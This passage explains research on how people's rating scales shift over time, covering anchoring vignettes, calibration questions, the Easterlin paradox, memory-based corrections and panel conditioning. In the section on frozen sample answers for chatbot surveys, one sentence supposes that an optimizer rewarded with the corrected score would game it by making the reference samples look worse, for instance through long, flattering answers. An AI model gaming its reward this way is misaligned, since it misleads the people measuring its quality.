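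Selective reporting has probably inflated the effect sizes from structural equation models. The reviewers could obtain sizes for only 111 of the 3,139 effects. Of these, 106 were for shifts that researchers had detected, and only five were for the roughly 2,900 effects where they had found no shift. The median of 0.22 for recalibration therefore describes shifts that researchers detected and reported, and the typical shift across all questions must be smaller.

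The reviewers had sizes for most then-test effects but ignored their direction, so random errors in opposite directions can't cancel out. With no recalibration, error alone would give a median effect size of about 0.1 in a study of 50 people. The median was 0.26 in studies with fewer than 57 participants and 0.15 in those with 255 to 410, but 0.20 in the largest studies.

Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones, could produce a similar pattern. A team that finds no response shift may publish only its results on the treatment and never use the term. The reviewers searched for "response shift" and a few related phrases, so they would miss that study. Some negative results are published, though nobody knows how many more are not. In another review, *Detection of response shift in health-related quality of life studies*, researchers found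 no shift in 9 of 35 applications of Oort's procedure.

Even a recalibration of 0.2 standard deviations could change the conclusion about whether a treatment worked. Carlier and colleagues' outpatients improved by 0.14 to 0.36 standard deviations on the seven kinds of symptom, so a recalibration of 0.2 could hide most of the benefit on some of them or account for all of it on others.

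## Fixed reference items and calibration questions

If everyone's standards change in the same way on every question, a statistical test of their answers can't detect the change, because there is nothing fixed to compare the answers with. Researchers can add a fixed item such as an anchoring vignette, a short description of an invented case that everyone rates on the scale they use for themselves. The case stays the same from year to year, so if someone's rating of it changes, something about the rater has changed.

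King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, developed the method to compare people in different countries. They quote the economist Amartya Sen on India, where people in Kerala live longest but report the most illness, while people in Bihar, where lives are short and medical care is very poor, report some of the least. To measure political influence, King and colleagues wrote five vignettes about people without clean drinking water. In one, Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who looks likely to win. In another, Moses can't vote and thinks nobody in government cares. Respondents rate how much say they have themselves, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say", and then rate the people in the vignettes on the same scale. The researchers replace each self-rating with its rank among that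 person's vignette ratings.

The tenant with the new windows could rate three invented flats each January, along with their own. Their own flat's rating would then fall in one of seven places, from below flat A (1) to above flat C (7), counting a tie with each flat as a separate place.

| | First January | Second January |
|---|---|---|
| Flat A: mouldy, with a boiler that often fails | 3 | 2 |
| Flat B: dry, but draughty and noisy | 7 | 5 |
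| Flat C: warm, silent and newly fitted | 9 | 8 |
| The tenant's own flat | 7 | 7 |
| Place of the tenant's own flat | 4 (level with B) | 5 (between B and C) |

The tenant rates their own flat 7 both times, but it ranks one place higher the second time. Flat B is much like their flat before the new windows, so the 5 they give Flat B in the second year estimates how they would now rate their own flat as it was then. A then-test would ask for that rating directly, but the tenant would have to remember what the flat was like before.

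The places show only an order, so the landlord can't tell how much the flat improved. If it improved again but was still worse than flat C, its place would stay at 5. King and colleagues also describe a statistical model that estimates where people put the boundaries between answers.

### Two assumptions and their tests

The method assumes response consistency, meaning that people use the answer categories the same way for themselves as for the invented people. A patient violates this assumption if they call their own health good "for my age" but compare the person in the vignette with a healthy 20-year-old. In Ubel and colleagues' experiment on perfect health, that difference in standard changed ratings by seven points out of 100.

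Anchoring vignettes also depend on vignette equivalence, the assumption that everyone sees a vignette as showing the same level of the same thing, apart from random error. Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, give the example of a character who sees a doctor every year. People in rich countries may assume the visits are preventive check-ups and a sign of good health, while people in poor countries may see them as a sign of illness.

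Early tests of vignette equivalence only checked whether people put the vignettes in the expected order. These tests were weak because people who saw every character as much sicker than other people did would still get the order right. Bago d'Uva and colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2011. If two groups see the vignettes alike, the distance between any two vignettes on the underlying health scale should be the same in both. Vignettes on mobility and cognition from a large English survey of older people failed this test.

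Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues then tested health vignettes from World Health Organization surveys of 52,388 people in ten countries, and similar ones from an American survey. The results for response consistency were encouraging. But people of different nationalities and social positions seemed to see the same characters as having different levels of health, so the vignettes did not make health ratings comparable between people. The test could understate these differences because it must use one vignette as a fixed reference point, so it can't detect when a group sees every character as sicker by the same amount.

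More concrete vignettes may help. In a study of Irish students' drinking, the vignettes gave the number of drinks each character had in a night, which leaves less room for interpretation. Pictures may help too. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* reports that image vignettes seem to satisfy response consistency better than text ones, but that different groups still interpret them differently.

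### When illness changes how the vignette looks

These failures matter less when the same person rates the same vignettes twice. Someone who takes a yearly doctor's visit as a sign of good health will probably read it the same way the second time, so the misreading cancels out. Some health studies therefore have patients rate the same invented patient before and after treatment to detect response shift.

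A life event can change how a person sees a vignette, and so change its rating, without changing the reporting function. Suppose a healthy woman gives 3 out of 10 to the life of an invented character who gets breathless on the stairs. She then develops lung disease, finds that such a life is better than she had imagined, and gives the character 5. Her rating of her own life falls from 8 to 6. If she has used the scale in the same way throughout, her satisfaction has fallen by two points. A researcher who treats the character's extra two points as leniency will subtract them from her 6 and conclude that her satisfaction has fallen by four.

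This is a realistic worry, because Lacey and colleagues found that lung patients rank lung disease higher than other people do. The researcher could instead use a vignette about a long commute, since lung disease is less likely to change how the patient sees commuting. But if she has become more lenient only about health, her rating of the commute won't show it.

### Dark circles and curved lines

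Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, extended this idea with reference items unrelated to anyone's life, which they call calibration questions. The right answer to each question, whatever it is, should be the same for everyone. Nine of the 18 questions were visual: how dark a circle is, how curved a line is, and how large a region is on the map of an invented continent. The other nine were vignettes about memory, access to information, and crime. An online sample of 3,358 Americans answered these questions and 33 questions about their own well-being, all on a slider from 0 to 100.

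People who gave higher numbers to the shapes also tended to give higher numbers to their own lives. The correlation was only 0.12, but it is hard to explain except by differences in how people habitually use the slider. The correlation between vignette ratings and life ratings was 0.39. Some of that may arise because people fill in a vignette's missing details from their own lives. If so, a correction based on vignettes would remove real differences in well-being.

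Benjamin and colleagues describe each person's habits with a straight line:

person's answer = a + b × average answer

Suppose the average answers for three circles are 40, 60 and 80, and one person answers 50, 60 and 70. The line that fits has a = 30 and b = 0.5, so this person uses half as much of the scale as the average person. If they rate their life satisfaction at 65, that is equivalent to (65 − 30)/0.5 = 70 on the average person's scale. The stretch is b, and a larger b spreads the answers out, which is the opposite of what a larger d does in Prati and Senik. The shift is how far a person's line lies above or below the average line, measured near 60, where differences in stretch affect it least.

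Shift and stretch varied widely between people. The shift had a standard deviation of about 8 points, and 95% of people had a stretch between 0.4 and 1.6. If two people at the ends of that range both became 10 points more satisfied on the average person's scale, one would report a gain of 4 points and the other a gain of 16.

Even 18 questions are too few to correct one person's score. The typical standard error of an individual's stretch was 0.27, so the person in the example could easily have a stretch of 0.23 or 0.77. If their line still passes through 60, their corrected score could be anywhere from about 67 to 82. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct averages and other statistics for the whole sample.

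The correction made little difference to how life satisfaction varies with income, marriage and other characteristics, but it changed several results for anxiety. Different groups use the scale similarly near 70, the average for life satisfaction, but less similarly near 55, the average for freedom from anxiety. Measured inequality in well-being (its variance) fell by more than half, but only about a fifth of that reduction came from correcting for scale use. The rest came from removing random error.

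The same caution applies to the validation test, in which people rated their own height on the slider and also gave it in feet and inches. With both measures standardized, perfect agreement would give a slope of 1. The correction raised the slope from 0.49 to 0.85 for height, and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. This is good evidence that the corrected numbers are better, but some of the improvement comes from removing random error, so the full increase overstates the benefit of correcting for scale use.

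General habits, which affect every topic, accounted for about three fifths of the differences in scale use. The rest was specific to particular topics, and calibration questions about circles can't correct for it.

About seven weeks later, 2,472 people answered the calibration questions again. About 89% of the variance in stretch was persistent, but only 55% of the variance in shift was. If the 55% figure applies to the whole sample, a person's answers would typically move up or down by about 7 points out of 100 between the surveys even if their satisfaction hadn't changed. Random movements like this mostly cancel out in a large group, so they are a much bigger problem when tracking individuals. Benjamin and colleagues leave it to later work to use calibration questions to correct studies of hedonic adaptation.

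### Unequal steps

Few of the people Fabian and colleagues interviewed seemed to treat the numbers on the scale as evenly spaced. If everyone spaced them unevenly in the same way, calibration questions wouldn't reveal it, because they only compare people with each other.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then space the eleven numbers along a line to match the steps they had in mind. They measured unevenness by C, the standard deviation of the gaps between numbers divided by its largest possible value. C is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. Their preferred estimate of average C is 0.17, and other methods mostly gave 0.12 to 0.17. About 36% of people said they had meant the steps to be equal.

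Kaiser and Lepinteur call a C of 0.17 mildly non-linear, but it still allows quite uneven steps. On an eleven-point scale, it means the standard deviation of the steps is about half the average step, so one step could easily be three times as large as another.

To see how much this matters, they recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers, looking for the smallest change in spacing that would overturn each result. Suppose a new version of an app moves half its users from 3 to 5 and the other half from 9 to 8. With equal steps, average satisfaction rises by half a point. But if the step from 8 to 9 is 1.4 times the average step, and the steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5 are each 0.7 times the average, the gain disappears, which takes a C of only about 0.06. If both halves had moved up, no spacing could have reversed the result.

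About a quarter of the estimates from well-being research could change sign with a plausible amount of unevenness, meaning a C of up to 0.2, but most of these were for background variables that the papers didn't print. Almost none of the statistically significant estimates that the papers' conclusions relied on could change sign, though around 85% of those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose significance.

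The relative sizes of effects were much less reliable. In American data, assuming equal steps between scale points, about $226,000 a year in extra income would offset the lower life satisfaction that goes with unemployment. With a C of 0.2, the figure could range from $186,000 to $312,000. A landlord with a clearly significant result can therefore be fairly confident that new windows please tenants, but not that they please them twice as much as a new kitchen.

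All of this assumes the spacing stays the same between surveys, so it doesn't show that scores from different years are comparable. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organization, says differences in scale use are also usually too small to reverse the direction of an effect. But it adds that researchers have not checked whether the different methods for detecting these differences agree. Its pilot survey tried several methods on the same 128 people, too few to show whether the methods agree.

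### Frozen sample answers

A company that surveys its chatbot's users every six months could use fixed items in the same way. Before the first survey, the product team chooses four sample answers, from poor to excellent, and never changes them. In every survey, users rate the answers they have been getting lately and then rate the four samples on the same scale, in random order. The team shouldn't combine the two kinds of rating into one question, such as whether the chatbot is better than the third sample. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* reports that asking people to compare themselves directly with a vignette makes their answers inconsistent and less informative.

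| Average rating | First survey | Second survey | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Sample B | 5.0 | 4.6 | −0.4 |
| Sample C | 7.0 | 6.2 | −0.8 |
| Sample D | 9.0 | 7.8 | −1.2 |
| Chatbot's recent answers | 7.0 | 7.0 | |

The chatbot scored 7.0 in both surveys, but the samples' ratings fell by 0.6 on average. Correcting for that average drop gives the chatbot a gain of 0.6, which is too low because the ratings of good answers fell the most. A 7.0 in the second survey is halfway between the ratings of samples C and D, which scored 7.0 and 9.0 in the first survey. It is therefore equivalent to 8.0 on the first survey's scale, a gain of 1.0. The team therefore needs samples close in quality to the chatbot's real answers. It should also correct the average score rather than each user's score.

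Users may recognize a sample and repeat their old rating, which would hide a change in their standards. A sample about current events will go out of date and deserve a lower rating. Users may also rate an answer to a stranger's question more leniently than one they rely on themselves, which would violate response consistency.

The drift is harder to interpret. Users may have become stricter, or they may have grown used to good answers and now take less pleasure in them. The samples' ratings fall in both cases, because users rate their own reactions to the sample answers, and those reactions can fade. If users' pleasure did fade, the uncorrected 7.0 accurately reported how satisfied they were. The corrected 8.0 shows how good the chatbot's answers are by the first survey's standards, which is useful but not the same as latent satisfaction.

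Adding some of Benjamin and colleagues' circles would narrow down the cause a little. If the ratings of the circles fell too, users probably became stricter about everything. If only the samples' ratings fell, the cause could be adaptation or a stricter standard for chatbots in particular.

The team could also give the new version to a random half of its users. Drift that affects both halves equally then cancels out, with no need for samples. But if the new version raises its users' standards, only that half will rate more strictly, and the comparison will understate the gain.

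An optimizer shouldn't get the corrected score as its reward, because it could raise that score by making the samples look worse. If users got used to a chatbot's long, flattering answers, four plain samples might seem curt to them. They would rate the samples lower, and the correction would count that drop as an improvement in the chatbot.

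## Long-running surveys of life satisfaction

National surveys go back much further than most patient studies, but they almost never contain vignettes or other fixed items. Economists who want to know whether life satisfaction in a country has risen since the 1950s can use only the questions that interviewers asked at the time.

### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, although Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox. O’Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, gives the modern version, which compares many countries. At any one time, richer countries are happier on average, but happiness doesn't rise faster in countries whose economies grow faster over the long run. In Nigeria, for example, GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990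 and 2012, while average life satisfaction fell.

In *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2008) made the best-known challenge to the claim that economic growth does not raise satisfaction. They argued that the early surveys were so few and noisy that researchers had mistaken a lack of evidence for evidence of no effect. They related satisfaction to the logarithm of income, so that every doubling of income counts equally. The slope was similar when they compared people within a country, rich countries with poor ones, and the same countries over time, though the estimates over time were very uncertain.

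O'Connor replies that short series are misleading. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers with the economy, so a survey that covers only the recovery will show both rising. In Slovenia, surveys began after communism collapsed and therefore missed the decline. This reply is good where the data cover only a decade or so, but weaker for Japan and the United States, which have long records in which the questions or their coding changed.

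The two sides may also be closer than they sound. Easterlin and O'Connor's largest estimate, from data on up to 123 countries, is that an extra percentage point of annual growth would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. A country that grew that much faster for a century would end up 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. American GDP per person rose by about the same factor between 1959 and 2008, so by this estimate Americans should have gained about a point. The dispute is over whether reported satisfaction rises slightly or not at all. If a 7 now stands for a better life than it used to, both a flat trend and a slightly rising one could greatly understate how much people's lives have improved.

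### What people get used to

Easterlin's explanation of the paradox relies partly on adaptation. Panel surveys are the best way to look for adaptation because they question the same people every year. Prati and Senik used 27,485 year-to-year changes from the German Socio-Economic Panel in the 1980s to estimate how much scores on a 0-to-10 scale moved in the year of an event. The last column of the table gives the longer-run pattern from other studies.

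| Event | Change in the first year | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | +0.21 | Gain fades after a short time |
| Death of a partner | −0.60 | Almost complete recovery in about eight years |
| Losing a job | −0.84 | Loss tends to last |
| New disability | −0.14 | Very little recovery from full disability |

The row on disability combines two different groups. The −0.14, which is too small to distinguish from zero, covers people with any degree of disability. The poor recovery was among people certified as fully disabled in the German data that Diener and colleagues reviewed. The figure for widowhood is also uncertain because it comes from only 70 deaths.

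*Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* (Greyling and Rossouw, 2024) quotes the psychologist Richard Lucas's conclusion that "adaptation is not inevitable, and life events do matter". The table supports Lucas, since people seem to get used to marriage, and slowly to widowhood, but much less to unemployment or severe disability.

Some of this apparent adaptation could still be rescaling. To test this, Reto Odermatt and Alois Stutzer compared how satisfied Germans said they were in a given year with how they rated that same year twelve months later. According to Prati and Senik, Odermatt and Stutzer concluded that rescaling could not fully explain how satisfaction changed after major events.

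Parenthood may be one of the events for which scale recalibration matters. New parents' scores fell by 0.15 in the year of the birth. But in retrospect, parents also rated the year before the birth lower than they had at the time. Once Prati and Senik corrected for this, the fall became a gain of 0.05 or 0.20, depending on how the scale had changed. A baby may raise parents' idea of the best possible life, or parents may be motivated to remember life before the baby as less pleasant than it was.

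People who moved to New Zealand after winning a migration lottery earned much more than unsuccessful applicants but did not report higher well-being. The researchers attributed this to rescaling, though hedonic adaptation would explain it equally well.

### American ladder ratings from 1959 to 2008

Prati and Senik then applied the same correction to 19 American surveys spanning half a century, in which people reported where they stood on the Cantril ladder and where they had stood five years earlier. The pollster Hadley Cantril ran the first in 1959, and Gallup ran the rest. Each survey had different respondents, and most had between 1,000 and 1,600.

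Prati and Senik correct the scores in a chain, one five-year period at a time. In the first period, Americans rated their lives 6.59 on average. In 1964 they rated their current lives 6.81 and their lives five years earlier 5.92. Prati and Senik estimate that people remember their past satisfaction as 0.12 points lower than it was, so they raise the 5.92 to 6.04. On their reading, the same earlier lives scored 6.59 on the old scale and 6.04 on the new one.

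If the scale only shifted, it moved up by 0.55, and the 6.81 of 1964 is worth 7.36 on the 1959 scale. If it only stretched, each step became 6.59/6.04, or 1.09, times as large, and the 6.81 is worth 7.43. The next period adds another shift or multiplies in another stretch. With LS for the current rating and R for the rating of five years earlier, the two versions are:

latent satisfaction (shift only) = LS + the sum of all (previous LS − R − 0.12)

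latent satisfaction (stretch only) = LS × the product of all previous LS/(R + 0.12)

| Period | Current rating | Rating of five years earlier | Corrected, shift only | Corrected, stretch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–63 | 6.59 | 5.91 | 6.59 | 6.59 |
| 1964–68 | 6.81 | 5.92 | 7.36 | 7.43 |
| 1969–73 | 6.52 | 5.62 | 8.13 | 8.43 |
| 1979–83 | 6.57 | 5.84 | 9.63 | 10.75 |
| 1994–98 | 7.10 | 5.70 | 11.72 | 14.92 |
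| 2004–08 | 7.11 | 6.57 | 12.68 | 17.21 |

The current ratings rose by only half a point, and the increases came when one series of surveys replaced another. The corrected figures nearly double from their 1959 level if the scale only shifted, and rise to just over 2.5 times that level if it only stretched. Prati and Senik point out that this rise is similar to the growth in GDP per person.

The size of the gain is easier to judge by placing 1959 on the 2008 ladder, where the average life of that year would score 2.7 if the scale had stretched and 1.0 if it had shifted. An ordinary American's life in 1959 would then have been close to the worst that people in 2008 thought possible, which is hard to believe. Prati and Senik call both the flat series and the corrected one extreme, because the first assumes that nobody rescales and the second that nobody adapts. They expect the truth to lie somewhere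 between.

To see whether people notice their own rescaling, an online survey asked Americans how their idea of the best possible life had changed in five years. It had risen for 42%, fallen for 20% and stayed the same for 38%. About half said that their idea of the worst possible life had not changed, which fits a stretching of the scale better than a shift of the whole scale. But the question gave the example of someone whose ideal income had risen from $200,000 to $250,000, and after several years of high inflation, people could want more dollars without wanting a better life.

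### How much depends on memory

The figure of 0.12 comes from a survey of 1,647 Americans in January 2024. They rated their lives, and two weeks later they rated how their lives had been at the time of the first rating. The second rating was 0.12 points lower on average. People's standards can hardly change in two weeks, so Prati and Senik attribute the difference to memory. They assume that the average error is the same over five years.

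As support, they found that 557 people in Britain recalled their monthly income from one year ago and from two years ago with equal accuracy, on average. But people can misremember a salary without having a general belief about whether salaries rise. They may well believe that life tends to get better. That belief implies almost no change over two weeks and a noticeable one over five years, so the two-week test would not detect it.

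A habitual belief that life used to be worse could account for nearly the whole result. Across the surveys, Americans rated their lives five years earlier 0.74 points below the present on average. If they always did this out of habit, and their lives and standards never changed, each link in the chain would add 0.62 points (0.74 − 0.12). The nine links after the first period would then add 5.6 points, compared with the actual gain of 6.1 in the shift-only version.

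That gain would vanish if people underrated their lives of five years ago by 0.8 points instead of 0.12. Prati and Senik still found an increase with errors of up to 0.6, but at 0.6 the shift-only gain shrinks to about 1.8 points.

For 1998, Prati and Senik list a current rating of 7.10, a past rating of 5.70, and a difference of 0.40, although the two ratings differ by 1.40. If the listed difference is the misprint, the results don't change. If either rating is off by one point, the error carries through to every later year, lowering the final shift-only figure from 12.7 to 11.7 and the stretch-only gain from 2.6 times the 1959 level to about 2.2. No other survey covers 1994 to 1998, and only the averages from this one are available.

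The correction also requires people to recall how they felt. If they instead recall their circumstances, as Easterlin thought, Americans who had grown richer would rate their poorer past lower every time, and the chained line would rise with income even if nobody felt any better. The close match with GDP therefore isn't evidence for rescaling over the hedonic treadmill.

Prati and Senik have other evidence that the corrected scores measure something real. In a British panel of 990 people, events such as a new job or paying off a debt explained about 3% of the variation in how people's reported satisfaction changed over a year, but 10 to 11% of the variation in the corrected changes. This is a real improvement, but it could occur even if people's standards stayed the same. The corrected change compares two ratings from the same interview, so a bad mood that day lowers both and largely cancels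 out. Someone who has just found a job will also remember not having one, and may rate their past satisfaction lower as a result.

Harrison (2025) notes in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* that Prati and Senik themselves had reached a different conclusion in 2022. They found that people recalled their earlier happiness accurately. They thought this was more likely because people's standards had stayed the same than because bad memories and changed standards had cancelled each other out.

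### Lockdown and war

People don't rate their past lower in bad years, so habit alone can't explain why they do so at other times. In 2023, the year after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainians rated their lives at an average of 4.67 on the ladder, almost the same as the 4.66 of 2018. But when Gallup asked them in 2023 to rate their lives five years earlier, the average was 6.56. With the correction, Prati and Senik find that latent satisfaction fell by 1.4 points if the scale shrank and by 2.0 if it shifted down.

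This is the most persuasive of their cases, because few people would believe that Ukrainians were as satisfied during the invasion as before it. Millions had left the country by 2023, so the two surveys cover somewhat different populations, but that can't explain why the same respondents rated their own past nearly two points above their present. They may still have been remembering that 2018 was peaceful rather than how satisfied they were at the time, in which case ordinary life in 2018 may have looked much better to them by 2023 than it had felt.

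The evidence from the pandemic is weaker. Germans reported slightly more satisfaction in 2020 (7.69) than in 2019 (7.61), although anxiety and depression rose by about a quarter worldwide. In 2022, participants in the German panel rated each of the previous years, and they gave 2020 only 6.58, against 7.17 for 2019. The corrected series for Germany adds 0.12 to these later ratings, so its accuracy depends on people's memories in 2022. By then people knew 2020 as the year of the pandemic, which may have influenced those memories.

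In an annual French survey, people rated both their current lives and their lives a year earlier, so they judged 2020 while it was happening. That year, they rated both at 6.72. Prati and Senik report that latent satisfaction fell by about 0.11 points that year, but the entire fall comes from their memory correction, which they had estimated from Americans. A year later, French people rated 2020 at only 5.96. Their standards may have recovered when the lockdowns ended, or they may have come to remember 2020 as worse than it had seemed at the time.

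People's moods may also really have recovered. Greyling and Rossouw used software to score the sentiment of tweets from ten countries, so nobody had to choose a number on a scale. Happiness fell after lockdowns began and returned to its earlier level in the second week. After the invasion of Ukraine, recovery took until the third week, though none of the ten countries was at war. Tweets show only the mood of people who tweet, and a person can be cheerful online while thinking that life has got worse. But the finding makes the steady satisfaction scores of 2020 less surprising, and suggests that rescaling need not fully explain them.

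### Shrinking effects of life events

Harrison looked for rescaling without relying on memory. If the satisfaction scale has stretched, so that each point covers a larger change in satisfaction, and losing a job hurts as much as it ever did, people's scores should fall less than they used to when they lose a job.

Harrison tested this with about 650,000 observations from the German panel between 1991 and 2022, looking at five events: unemployment, separation, the death of a partner, a new relationship and moving in with a partner. Harrison set the effect of each event to 1 in the first five years, then averaged the five effects, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. By 2020–22 the average effect had fallen by about 35%.

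If the events still affect people's feelings as much as they did in the early 1990s, each step of the scale must now cover about 1.54 times as much satisfaction as it did then (1/0.65). The reported average of about 7.4 would then equal about 11 on the old scale. However, the method can't detect a shift of the whole scale, because a shift doesn't change the differences between scores. If the worst possible life had become about four points worse on the old scale, there would be no gain in satisfaction.

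The estimates for individual events also vary considerably around the average. The effects of unemployment and moving in together clearly shrank, and the effect of a new relationship probably did. The effects of separation and bereavement stayed about the same, whereas a stretched scale should shrink every effect by the same proportion. Harrison replies that the estimates for those two events are too imprecise to rule out a proportional decline. The effect of bereavement could have fallen by as much as 37% or risen by as much as 72%.

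The weights make the result harder to interpret because new relationships and moving in together account for 58% of the average in Harrison's preferred analysis, and both may mean something different now. Moving in together may have been a bigger step for a couple in 1992 than in 2019. Harrison allowed for people's ages and for how common each event was, but no survey records how big a step people felt they were taking.

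The effects could also have shrunk because people have more savings or better support. Harrison tested the savings explanation by letting the effect of each event vary with income, and the decline remained. This helps to rule out savings, but it also weakens the case for rescaling. If people had become stricter in their ratings because rising incomes raised their hopes, accounting for income should have removed at least some of the decline. Harrison accepts that any rescaling doesn't seem to follow the usual explanation.

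Uneven spacing between points on the scale is a smaller concern. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that people space the numbers only somewhat unevenly, and unevenness that stays the same for 30 years would not make effects shrink while average scores stay flat. Panel members also answer the same question every year, which may change how they answer.

Prati and Senik's result gives some support to Harrison's. A scale that stretches by 54% in about three decades grows by roughly 1.5% a year. Ratings of the past imply a stretch of about 2% a year in the United States and somewhat less in France. The methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is some evidence for the result. But the closest comparison, Germans' ratings in 2022 of their lives in 2017, implies only about 0.9% a year.

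### Low scores and leaving

People also act on how they feel, and acting doesn't require them to choose a number on a scale. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for between 20 and 34 years. The less satisfied people were with their home, partner, job or health in one year, the more likely they were to move house, separate, change jobs or go into hospital, respectively, in the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than facts such as income, education and marital status combined, though often only slightly.

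Kaiser and Oswald's results are good evidence that the scores carry information about how people feel. The results don't show that a 4 meant the same in 1990 as in 2018, because Kaiser and Oswald combined all the years.

Before the study of life events, Harrison posted a test online of whether people had become happier while the scale stretched. If so, low scores should have become worse at predicting exits. Instead, the link stayed stable or grew slightly stronger, which seemed to count against rescaling. Harrison took the post down after readers' comments raised doubts about the method, and began working with Kaiser and Oswald on a paper using a related method.

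One problem was the prediction itself, because stretching the scale can strengthen the link between satisfaction scores and quitting a job. Suppose that each unit of latent satisfaction lowers the chance of quitting by 2 percentage points, and that one step on the scale is one unit. If the scale stretches so that a step covers 1.5 units, each step lowers the chance by 3 points. The link weakens only if the relationship is curved enough that, among people who are already fairly satisfied, more satisfaction hardly lowers the chance of quitting. Kaiser and Oswald found some curvature, but the relationships were mostly close to straight lines.

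If the relationship between satisfaction and exits is linear, the stretch that Harrison infers from life events should have made the link about 54% stronger, but it has strengthened only slightly. Together, the two results fit better with a scale that has barely stretched and life events that affect people less than they used to. But the evidence from exits is also weak. Divorce probably carries less stigma than it did in 1990, and changing jobs is more common, so people may now leave at a level of dissatisfaction that they would once have tolerated.

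## What repeated questioning does to the answers

The German panel began in 1984, and by its fourth year far fewer members rated their life satisfaction at 9 or 10 than in its first. Wooden and Li report in *Panel Conditioning and Subjective Well-being* that another German survey, which put almost the same question to different people each time, found no such change over those years. The drop in the panel probably occurred because taking part changed how members answered, not because Germans had become less satisfied.

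Researchers call it panel conditioning when people give different answers because they have been surveyed before. The woman with long COVID changed what she meant by a 7 because she fell ill, and she would have done so even if nobody had ever surveyed her. Panel conditioning can happen without such an event. It may involve recalibration, if answering the question teaches people to rate more strictly, but answering may also change how satisfied they feel.

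Survey fatigue occurs when people get tired of the questions and skip them or answer without thinking. Mood can also affect the answers. Chadi (2012) found in *I would really love to participate in your survey!* that members of a German panel reported lower life satisfaction when they showed signs of disliking the interview.

Dropout can change the average even if nobody changes their answer. If 50 tenants answer 8 and 50 answer 6, the average is 7. If 20 of the tenants who answered 6 then stop replying, the average rises to 7.25.

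### Newcomers and long-standing members

If everyone in an annual panel joined in 1984, they all give their fifth answer in 1988. A fall between the first and fifth answers could therefore come from practice at answering or from worsening conditions in the country. Researchers can separate the two when the panel adds a refreshment sample, a new random sample of the population. Newcomers and long-standing members then answer the same question in the same year, but only the long-standing members have answered it before.

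Van Landeghem (2014), in *A Test Based on Panel Refreshments for Panel Conditioning*, compared how newcomers and long-standing panel members in Germany and Switzerland rated their lives, adjusting for age, education, marital status and employment. On the 0-to-10 scale, German newcomers' ratings were 0.34 to 0.74 points higher than those of long-standing members, depending on the year and region. Swiss newcomers' ratings were 0.18 points higher.

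Dropout could distort these gaps, because the long-standing members are the ones who stayed. Van Landeghem therefore repeated the comparison using only newcomers who stayed for at least three more years. The gaps grew to between 0.42 and 0.76 in Germany and to 0.22 in Switzerland. Less satisfied people are more likely to leave, so dropout had made the effect look smaller than it was. Some Germans had been in the panel for two decades, so requiring newcomers to stay three more years may still correct too little.

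The effect builds up over several interviews. The table shows how much higher people rated their lives at each of their first five interviews than people who had already answered at least five times.

| Interview | West Germany | East Germany | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Second | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Third | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Fourth | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
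| Fifth | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

In West Germany, reported satisfaction drops between the first and third interviews by about as much as the first-year gain from marriage in the same panel. An economist who ignored this drop could mistake the effect of practice at answering for adaptation.

Newcomers might also differ from long-standing members because the panel recruited them differently. The British panel avoids this problem because its organizers split one sample at random into 24 monthly groups, then first interviewed half of the groups in 2009 and the other half in 2010. In each later year, the early half had answered one more time than the late half. Van Landeghem (2019), in *Stable Traits but Unstable Measures?*, compared about 12,000 people who had completed all five rounds. The early half reported lower satisfaction each year, and three of the four differences were significant, at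 3% to 4% of a standard deviation.

Each of these differences measures the effect of one extra interview. If they add up, the three significant ones come to about 11% of a standard deviation, or 0.2 points on a 0-to-10 scale with a standard deviation of 1.8. But a constant gap would also appear if the early half had been a little less satisfied from the start. Van Landeghem checked this by comparing the two halves' first answers. The early half's average in 2009 was slightly higher than the late half's in 2010 (5.21 against 5.20 on a 7-point scale), so chance differences between the halves probably don't explain the result.

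### The Australian disagreement

Wooden and Li, however, concluded from ten years of data on 21,280 members of an Australian panel that researchers could mostly ignore the effect of panel conditioning on average life satisfaction. Average life satisfaction fell by only 0.15 points between people's first and tenth interviews. After adjusting for dropout, health, income and other circumstances, they found that men's ratings were about 0.1 points lower by the tenth interview, a difference that was not significant, and that women's had risen slightly.

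In a later paper, Van Landeghem explains why this kind of analysis is fragile. Wooden and Li compared each person with themselves at other times, while adjusting for age. For someone who never misses a round, age and the number of interviews both rise by one each year, so researchers can't separate their effects. The estimate then depends on the curve they assume for age and on people who skipped a round and came back. Some of those people may have been absent because of a divorce or an illness that still affects their satisfaction. In a simulation, Van Landeghem made absence non-random for only 6.2% of the later observations, and the estimates were badly wrong.

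In a simpler comparison, Wooden and Li report that first-time respondents averaged 7.94 in 2001 and a refreshment sample averaged 8.00 in 2011. Newcomers' ratings were therefore slightly higher in 2011, while existing members' ratings had drifted down. This suggests a gap of roughly 0.2 points, close to the Swiss figure, although the original members were also ten years older by then.

Repeated questioning therefore probably lowers life satisfaction ratings in all four countries, but by much more in Germany. Van Landeghem suggests that the Swiss effect may be smaller because interviewers there use the telephone. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the Australian effect is also smaller and most Australian interviews are face to face, as in Germany.

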